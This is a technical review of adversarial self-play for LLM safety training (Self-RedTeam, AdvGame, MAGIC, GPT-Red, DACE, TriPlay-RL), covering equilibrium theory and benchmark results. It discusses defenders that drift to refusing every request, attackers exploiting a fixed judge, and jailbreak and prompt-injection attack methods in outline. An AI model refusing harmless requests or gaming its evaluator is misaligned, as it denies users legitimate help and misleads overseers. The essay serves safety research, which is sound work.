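In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) object that a useless defender can satisfy the theorem. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts and the defender refuses everything. The defender can't earn more than 0 on these prompts, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender below 0, so neither gains by changing strategy. An ideal defender, which refuses malicious prompts and answers all others as helpfully as it safely can, is also in equilibrium with this attacker.

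Both of these equilibria give the defender a payoff of 0, although La Malfa and colleagues present them as the ones with its lowest and highest payoffs. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value. The two defenders behave differently only on prompts that the attacker never sends.

Correcting this makes the objection stronger. Equilibria are interchangeable, so as long as some malicious prompts exist, the equilibrium defenders are exactly those whose average reward is at least 0 on every prompt. These include both helpful defenders and defenders that refuse everything, and we can't distinguish them by payoff or exploitability.

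The problem is worse in Safety Self-Play, a similar method that Wang, Wang and colleagues describe in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026). A judge scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). The defender's reward falls from 1 to 0 as the score rises, and the attacker's reward is 1 minus the defender's. All the training requests are harmful, so a defender that always refuses gets the maximum reward against every attacker.

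Wang and colleagues also keep a pool of past failures and retrain on them, favouring those with low rewards and those rarely replayed, which should help prevent forgetting. On Qwen2.5-7B, six kinds of attack succeeded 39% to 95% of the time without a defence and at most 3% of the time after training. But a model that refused every request would do even better on that measure.

Liu and Jaques later joined some of their critics in writing *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which accepts the objection. It proposes aiming instead for the defender that, among those that never fail, is most helpful to harmless users in the worst case. It also shows that a theorem about single prompts doesn't cover whole conversations, because whether a reply is safe can depend on something much earlier in the exchange. The paper proves that, in general, a defender that sees only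 a fixed number of recent prompts can't guarantee both zero failures and any helpfulness.

### The rewards used in training

The game that Liu and colleagues actually train on differs from the one in the theorem. A classifier called WildGuard labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender's main reward has two parts:

- It gains h points for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one.
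- It gains f points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses f for the opposite.

The attacker gets the negative of both parts of the defender's reward. Always refusing is not an equilibrium strategy, because the attacker could send a harmless prompt and cut the defender's reward from h + f to h − f.

The new rewards support a stronger theorem than the published one. A defender that refused every harmful prompt and gave a harmless answer to every other prompt would earn h + f each time, which is the maximum reward. If such a defender exists, the value of the game is h + f, and every equilibrium defender must earn that on every prompt. It must therefore be both safe and willing to answer, as judged by WildGuard. This holds even if the defender's replies are random, because its average reward can equal the maximum only if every reply earns the maximum.

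Two further rewards are not zero-sum. Both players earn points for putting their private reasoning in the right format, and the attacker earns points for rewriting requests without changing whether they are harmful. Liu and colleagues treat these terms as constraints on the players, which is reasonable because the attacker's term depends only on its own rewriting and the defender can always use the right format.

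Training also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model and, in the main version, supervised examples of ordinary conversation. Both can pull the final model away from the game's equilibrium.

### How much safer did the models become?

The WildJailbreak benchmark contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. The table compares self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of prompts. Both methods use the supervised examples.

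| Starting model | Attack success before training | Defender only | Self-play | Harmless requests answered, defender only | Harmless requests answered, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 89.4% | 80.6% |

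Most of the improvement also occurs without self-play. Adding self-play reduces attack success by a further 5 to 19 percentage points, but the models then answer fewer harmless requests. On HarmBench, another set of attacks, the two methods differ by no more than two points for the first three models.

The paper's abstract reports a 65.5% improvement on WildJailbreak over defenders trained on static attacks. This matches the drop from 69.5% to 24.0% for the last model in the table, but in that comparison only the self-play run used the supervised examples. The reduction is 44% when both methods use them and 23% when neither does.

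In her talk, Jaques reports up to 95% fewer harmful outputs than conventionally trained models, with only about 5% more refusals. The ICML results include a reduction of that size for Llama 3.1 8B, from 6.3% to 0.3%, but it was measured on undisguised harmful requests.

Self-play also produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse than those from training against a fixed defender, where the attacker kept returning to a few themes. This supports letting both sides learn, even if training doesn't converge.

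These defenders are still far from the equilibrium in the theorem. Liu and colleagues tested them with random sampling turned off, so an attack that works once should work every time. One such prompt can keep the defender's reward at the minimum, even if the defender handles every other prompt well. The theorem concerns this worst case, whereas benchmarks measure average performance.

Training can also drift towards refusing everything, even when the rewards discourage it. Without private reasoning or the supervised examples, the Llama model with its safety training removed let only 6.2% of the WildJailbreak attacks through, but it answered 47% of the harmless requests. With private reasoning it answered 91.8%. The ordinary Llama model showed a similar pattern, while both Qwen models still answered most harmless requests without private reasoning.

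### Do shared weights weaken the attacker?

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that a model can't put enough pressure on itself. Let D be the direction in which a small change to the weights most improves the defender's replies, and A the direction that most improves the attacks. With shared weights, each training step moves along the sum of the two:

A + D = average of r × [∇ log π(reply) − ∇ log π(prompt)].

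Here r is the defender's reward, and ∇ log π of a text is the direction that makes the model more likely to write it. La Malfa and colleagues consider two cases:

1. If the attack fails, r is positive. The step makes the reply more likely and the prompt less likely. They argue that the model learns to avoid prompts it can already handle instead of finding stronger attacks.
2. If the attack succeeds, r is negative. The step reinforces the prompt while suppressing the reply that let it succeed. They argue that these changes collide in the shared weights, and that both roles end up in a "stagnant middle ground".

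The first case doesn't depend on shared weights, because a separate attacker would also learn to avoid failed attacks. Liu and colleagues also compare each player's rewards with the average for that role. If one attack in ten succeeds and rewards are 1 or −1, the attacker's average is −0.8. A success is then 1.8 above average and a failure is 0.2 below it, so each success counts nine times as much as each failure. Liu and colleagues found this separate averaging particularly important for good performance.

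In the second case, the changes affect different texts written under different instructions. La Malfa and colleagues leave the instructions out of their notation, but the instructions allow one network to follow two strategies. The changes conflict only if making the model better at one role makes it worse at the other.

To show how a defender update affects the attacker, they take a small step of size η along D alone. They give the change in the attacker's payoff as η(A · D), where A · D is positive if the two directions are broadly aligned and negative if they oppose each other. This leaves out the attacker's loss from facing a better defender. The full first-order change is

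η(A · D − |D|²).

The −|D|² term is the ordinary effect of a better defence and would also appear with separate models. Only A · D comes from sharing weights. If it is negative, training the defender also makes the model a worse attacker. If it is positive, the model gets better at both roles, and if it is near zero, sharing matters little. A conflict is therefore possible, but we can't tell from this argument whether it occurs or how large it is.

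Matching pennies shows what such a conflict could do. Suppose the same weights determine both players' strategies, x and y, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the directions in weight space that change x and y. With very small steps, the players still circle the same equilibrium, but at √(1 − c²) times the usual speed, or 87% when c = 0.5. Learning stops only when c is 1 or −1, which forces the players to use either the same strategy or exactly opposite ones.

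The evidence from language models is mixed. Self-RedTeam's attacker found more diverse attacks than one trained against a fixed defender, so sharing weights with a learning defender did not stop it from exploring. But Liu and colleagues found that their attacker sometimes refused to write harmful prompts, which they attribute to the shared weights. They consider these refusals a useful safeguard, but the refusals also mean the defender faces fewer attacks.

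### When the training signal cancels completely

Learning can stop if the same output plays both roles. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that reinforces outputs scoring above their group's average.

In their setting, each output proposes strategies for both players of a zero-sum matrix game. Suppose the trainer scores output i as r for the row player and −r for the column player, and puts all the scores in one group.

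1. Every score has a matching negative, so the group's average is exactly zero.
2. GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation σ, which gives output i a weight of r/σ in one role and −r/σ in the other.
3. Both weights multiply the same direction, the one that makes output i more likely, so they cancel.

This happens in every batch, whatever the rewards are. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, that penalty still pulls the model back to where it started, but does nothing else. Nie and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding each output for proposing a pair of strategies with low exploitability.

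The result doesn't cover separate copies of the model or roles whose scores go into groups that don't mirror each other. It also doesn't apply to Self-RedTeam, where the attacker's prompt and the defender's reply are different texts. Averaging each role's scores separately would not by itself fix the problem in Nie and colleagues' setting, because the weights would still cancel if both groups contained the same outputs with opposite scores.

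### Giving each role its own adapter

To separate the roles, La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. They freeze the original model and give each role a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of additional weights. Training one adapter can't change the other, so the players affect each other only through the texts they write. Their adapters add 50 to 250 million weights, about 1% to 3% of the model. Training them takes far fewer resources than training two complete models, though some developers do use separate models. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, describes training an attacker alongside a collection of defender models.

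The table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak and on DAN, a set of known jailbreak prompts.

| Qwen2.5 model | Benchmark | Before training | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 3B | DAN | 67.7% | 60.3% | 32.0% |
| 7B | WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 7B | DAN | 61.3% | 42.3% | 38.3% |
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
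| 14B | DAN | 64.7% | 46.7% | 44.6% |

Separate adapters did better than Self-RedTeam on all seven measures of safety against harmful requests at 3B, but Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven at 14B. This change suggests that sharing weights does not always remove the pressure on the defender. Small models may have less capacity to keep the two roles separate, or full retraining may damage them more. The 3B model's average score on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% under Self-RedTeam, but only to 73.8% with separate adapters.

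The 3B comparison also depends on a surprisingly weak baseline. Liu and colleagues reported that self-play reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on this model from 86.6% to 53.9%, while La Malfa and colleagues measured a drop from 94.9% to only 88.5%. The scores before training also differ, so the two tests were not identical.

The evidence that separate adapters produce stronger attackers is more consistent. La Malfa and colleagues gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to rewrite and tested the results on the original model, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Attackers with their own adapters succeeded 35% of the time at 3B and 24% at 7B, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. In cross-play, they succeeded against Self-RedTeam's defenders 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded against defenders with their own adapters only 6% of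 the time at both sizes.

According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the outputs, Self-RedTeam's 3B attacker often failed to write a complete prompt, which explains part of the gap at that size. These failures were much less common at 7B, so the gap there is better evidence of a difference in attacking skill.

Even so, the experiment doesn't establish that sharing weights caused the difference, because the new method also freezes the original model and gives the two roles different learning rates. Some adapter runs collapsed into nonsense, such as strings of exclamation marks, so the results depend on careful tuning. Training a single adapter for both roles, with everything else unchanged, would separate the effect of sharing weights from the effect of freezing the model.

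## What happens when attacker and defender are separate models with different aims?

Giving each role its own weights doesn't change the attacker's reward. In Self-RedTeam, that reward is mainly the negative of the defender's. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the wrong reward for red-teaming. The paper presents AdvGame, a method developed at Meta that trains two separate models with different aims.

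### Why red-teaming need not be zero-sum

The defender in AdvGame should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information instead. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could succeed on both kinds of request by confusing the defender into writing gibberish. Paulus and colleagues expect a zero-sum attacker to take this easy route, which would leave the defender unprepared for real misuse.

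They therefore reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. In a simplified version, each player scores 1 if the reply is what it wants and 0 otherwise:

| Reply to a harmful request | Defender | Attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compliance | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the last row, the game would be constant-sum. Gibberish makes it general-sum, because both players do badly.

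When the attacker's and defender's aims are not directly opposed, the zero-sum guarantees about average strategies and play against new opponents no longer hold. Even an equilibrium defender may be vulnerable to an attacker with other aims, such as one whose aim is gibberish.

Paulus and colleagues use a different argument to show that their game has a single equilibrium. Each player's objective includes a penalty for moving away from its original model. With this penalty, the defender has exactly one best way to answer each prompt, whichever prompts the attacker tends to send. The attacker then has exactly one best way to rewrite each request. The argument doesn't show that training reaches this equilibrium.

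The argument also assumes the defender's reply can depend on the original request and whether it is harmful, but in training the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses it for each. Suppose the attacker can word any request in style A or style B. If it uses A for harmful requests and B for harmless ones, the defender should deflect A and answer B. The attacker's best response is then to swap the styles, and the players can cycle as in matching pennies. AdvGame rejects rewrites that change a request's meaning, which should make shared prompts less common, but some questions are ambiguous however the attacker words them.

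### How AdvGame trains, and what it achieves

For each request, the attacker writes two prompts, and the defender answers each acceptable one twice. A judge model compares the results in pairs. Both players learn from these comparisons by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the other. Each player generates its texts using a running average of its weights, and the averaged models are also the final product.

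The table shows results on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. The "scores" version of AdvGame gives each reply a number instead of comparing pairs.

| Starting model | Method | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 69.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame, scores | 22.3% | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame, DPO | 8.5% | 94.4% |
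| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame, scores | 1.5% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame, DPO | 6.4% | 69.9% |

The DPO version is much safer than Self-RedTeam on Qwen but somewhat less helpful. On Llama the safety gain is smaller, and models trained with either method refuse more than a quarter of the harmless requests. The version with scores is closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate models and its attacker's reward. It answers fewer than half of the harmless requests on Llama, so these two changes alone don't ensure a good balance between safety and helpfulness.

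Paulus and colleagues also ran automated attacks against the finished Qwen models. Two attacks that search for readable prompts succeeded 7% and 10% of the time against the DPO version, compared with 37% and 40% against Self-RedTeam. An attack that searches for unreadable strings, which AdvGame doesn't train against, succeeded about equally often against both.

The defender was less robust when Paulus and colleagues froze the attacker, replaced comparisons with scores, or generated texts with the latest weights instead of the averaged weights. These results support the training method, but none of the experiments restored the zero-sum reward, so they don't test the argument about gibberish.

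### MAGIC and the best reply to every prompt

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps a zero-sum reward, apart from a formatting bonus for the attacker, but uses a stricter definition of equilibrium. The defender sees the prompt before it replies, so the game is sequential. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender gives a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends, and the attacker chooses the prompts that work best against those replies.

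The safety theorem defines a reply as safe if it earns the defender at least 0, and assumes that every prompt has a safe reply, such as a refusal. A best reply earns at least as much as that safe reply, so it is also safe. If the defender randomizes, it chooses only among best replies, so every reply it gives is safe.

This claim is stronger than the one for plain Nash equilibrium in two ways. First, a subgame-perfect defender can't randomize between safe and unsafe replies to a prompt, as a Nash defender sometimes can, because always giving the safe, helpful reply earns more. Second, it can't refuse everything, as long as some harmless prompt has a helpful reply worth more than a refusal, even if the attacker never sends that prompt.

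The proof does not use the attacker. According to the theorem, a defender that always gives the best reply will be safe if a safe reply is always available. The hard part is training such a defender.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. They approximate it by alternating between training the defender against a frozen attacker and training the attacker against a frozen defender. The defender gets no direct practice on prompts the attacker doesn't send, so it has to generalise from the others. Prompts the attacker rarely sends are almost as difficult. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and the defender always answers unsafely a prompt that the attacker sends once in a million rounds, the mistake lowers its average reward by at most two millionths of a point. A defender can therefore be very close to a best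 response on average and still fail every time on some prompts.

MAGIC does make models safer in practice, but its ablations complicate the case for training both players. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Attack success | Disguised harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Defender without an attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
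| Defender against a frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Both players | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

When the attacker and defender both learned, attacks succeeded more often than when the attacker was frozen, but the defender remained more willing to answer harmless requests.

Wen and colleagues also compared attackers and defenders from different stages of training. The attacker improved early on, the defender adapted, and the results then settled, which they interpret as an equilibrium. *DACE* (Yu, Wen et al., 2026), which shares several authors with MAGIC, later tested a MAGIC attacker on four models it had not trained against. Its average success rate was 43.9% after 150 training steps but 14.3% after 300, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker. This suggests that results can also settle because the attacker has become worse, even when the defender still has weaknesses.

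### GPT-Red and many defenders

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* describes the largest test of joint training so far. The test used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that another model will read, such as an email or web page. OpenAI calls the method self-play, although the attacker and defenders are separate models.

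The attacker and defender usually have asymmetric rewards. GPT-Red, the attacker, earns reward if the defender carries out the planted goal, and nothing if the attack breaks the rules of the exercise. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's original task. Both can fail, for example if the defender ignores the planted instruction but makes a mistake in the user's task. The zero-sum guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and OpenAI relies on experiments to support the method.

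In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI found that training the attacker against many defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, encouraged it to look for each defender's weaknesses. In a run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. This is a form of population training, but it lacks the equilibrium calculation that gives PSRO its guarantee.

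In OpenAI's smaller training runs, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, and recovered when the attacker found another. To check whether the attacker was losing earlier skills, OpenAI tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from every stage. Later attackers were nearly always better against all the defenders.

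This is good evidence that the attacker wasn't cycling in that run. If it had been, some later attackers would have done worse than earlier ones against the same defender. It doesn't rule out forgetting by the defender, as these invented success rates show:

| | Early defender | Late defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Early attacker** | 20% | 30% |
| **Late attacker** | 60% | 40% |

The late attacker is better against both defenders, but the late defender is more vulnerable to the early attacker than the early defender was. As in debate, detecting this regression requires testing later defenders against old attackers. OpenAI's other measurements are reassuring but less direct. The defenders' robustness on separate tests rose fairly steadily during training, and defenders trained against a learning attacker ended up more robust than those trained against frozen attackers.

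### How robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, and reports these results:

- In scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, even though it could test its attacks on the model first.
- GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from that competition, once OpenAI had corrected a grading error.
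- On attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. These tests included GPT-Red's strongest attacks, since OpenAI had trained the model only on the weaker half.
- On one difficult class of attack that arrives directly in the conversation, the share it resisted was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

GPT-5.1 had its own robustness training, but without attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the last comparison doesn't isolate GPT-Red's effect. The smaller runs are better evidence that a learning attacker helps, because they compared attackers directly. The GPT-5.6 results show that the combined training made the model much more robust, but not that GPT-Red and its defenders had reached an equilibrium.

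### Measuring attacker collapse and defender forgetting

Yu and colleagues define both problems precisely enough to measure. They sort attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles. If p is the share of attacks in a cell, the attacker's diversity is

−(sum of p ln p over all cells) / ln 120.

The score is 1 if the attacker uses every cell equally and 0 if it uses only one. An attacker that splits its attacks equally among ten cells scores 0.48. Attacker collapse means the score falls below a chosen threshold.

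Yu and colleagues measure defender forgetting using attacks that worked at some earlier step. For each attack, they subtract its success rate at that step from its success rate against the current defender. If the average difference is above a chosen tolerance, they count the defender as having forgotten.

Their method, DACE, adds a remedy for each problem to MAGIC's alternating training:

1. The attacker earns a bonus for attacks in cells that are rare in an archive of successful attacks. The bonus is the increase in the archive's diversity divided by the largest increase that any single attack could have produced, so it doesn't shrink as the archive grows. Unsuccessful attacks earn half as much.
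2. The defender trains on 64 new attacks and 32 from the archive at each step. An archived attack with s successes and f failures has an estimated success rate of (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). The program draws a random value around each estimate, with a wider spread for attacks it has tested less, and replays the attacks with the highest values. It also shrinks both counts by 10% every round, so old results gradually lose weight.

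The bonus takes the game further from zero-sum. It depends on whether the defender resists, and its size changes as the archive fills, so the earlier correction for penalties that depend only on a player's own strategy doesn't work here.

To test the remedies, Yu and colleagues removed them one at a time. They also replayed old attacks against the final defender from the same run:

| Version | Cells covered at step 300 | Success of attacks from step 100 | Success of attacks from step 300 |
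|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| No diversity bonus | 34.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| No replay | 99.1% | 24.5% | 12.8% |

Without the bonus, the attacker kept to about a third of the cells. Without replay, old attacks succeeded almost twice as often as recent ones, which is what forgetting would produce. Each remedy mainly affected the problem it was designed for, although these results come from one random seed.

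The replay figures don't quite establish forgetting as Yu and colleagues define it. Attacks entered the archive because they had succeeded, so their original success rate may well have been above 24.5%. In that case, the final defender had learned to resist many of them, though fewer than it would have with replay. To show that the defender had lost a skill, one would need to find an intermediate version that resisted the attacks better than the final one.

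In cross-play, the full method's later attackers and defenders both did better than earlier ones against each opponent. No defender lost to an attacker from an earlier round more than 1.9% of the time. These results show how the defenders fared, which the published GPT-Red comparison leaves unclear. The low success rates don't seem to come from a collapsed attacker, since DACE's final attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time against the four unfamiliar models.

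How much safer the defender became depends on the judge. Averaged over three seeds, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 6.9% of the time against DACE and 19.7% against MAGIC, according to the classifier that also supplied the training reward. When GPT-4o judged the main run of each method, the rates were 25.7% and 26.2%. DACE had a clearer advantage against automated attacks, also judged by GPT-4o, the strongest of which succeeded 42.8% of the time against DACE and 54.7% against MAGIC. A defender that retains what it learned can still be vulnerable to attacks unlike those in its training.

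### Training the evaluator as a third player

Both players can learn a fixed evaluator's mistakes over time, so *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates the attacker, defender and evaluator in turn. The defender earns −1 for a reply the evaluator classifies as unsafe, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe, helpful answer.

The evaluator learns from the majority vote of several outside models, so the other two players don't directly determine which verdicts it is trained to give. The payoffs still change whenever its verdicts do. Tan and colleagues don't analyse the equilibria of the three-player game.

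The evaluator's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2% with a four-billion-parameter model, from 54.9% to 64.3% with eight billion, and from 97.0% to 98.2% with fourteen billion. The two smaller evaluators were still wrong more than a third of the time. Attacks from JailBreakBench, a standard test set, succeeded against the largest defender 31.5% of the time before training and 4.6% after ten rounds. But its evaluator was already 97% accurate at the start, and no comparison run froze only the evaluator, so the results don't show whether training the evaluator helped make the defender safer.

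Tan and colleagues' other ablations tell us more about attacker collapse. They removed a penalty for repetitive attacks, the training of the other two players, or both. On a measure of diversity where higher is better, the attacker scored:

- 0.59 with both in place,
- 0.51 without the penalty,
- 0.16 when the other players didn't learn,
- 0.004 without either.

The last attacker repeated fixed templates. It beat one weak model 98% of the time but a stronger one less than 3% of the time. Opponents that learned did more to keep the attacks varied than the explicit penalty did.

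### Which remedies have theory, and which have evidence?

The remedies with the best theory are not the ones with the best evidence:

| Remedy | Theory | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to every prompt | Guarantees safe replies if the defender achieves it | None that training achieves it |
| Penalty for moving away from a reference model | Convergence proofs for small zero-sum games | Common in these methods, but its effect on cycling is untested |
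| Averaged weights | No guarantee for neural networks | Better safety in one comparison by Paulus and colleagues |
| Many defenders | Guarantees for zero-sum games if training keeps finding improvements | More varied attacks in OpenAI's runs, and stronger ones in Tan and colleagues' ablation |
| Diversity bonus | No convergence guarantee | Much wider coverage in Yu and colleagues' ablation |
| Replay of old attacks | Resembles fictitious play, which converges in zero-sum games | Better resistance to old attacks in the same ablation |
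| Training the evaluator | None | More accurate verdicts, but no separate test of the effect on safety |

Using many defenders, diversity bonuses and replay has the most direct support, because researchers measured the problem each is meant to fix. The next test of the diversity bonus and replay would be to repeat the ablations with several seeds and with judges not used in training. To support a claim of subgame-perfect equilibrium, a developer would need some way to bound how bad the defender's worst reply could be across prompts not tried in training or testing, which more runs of the same kind wouldn't provide.
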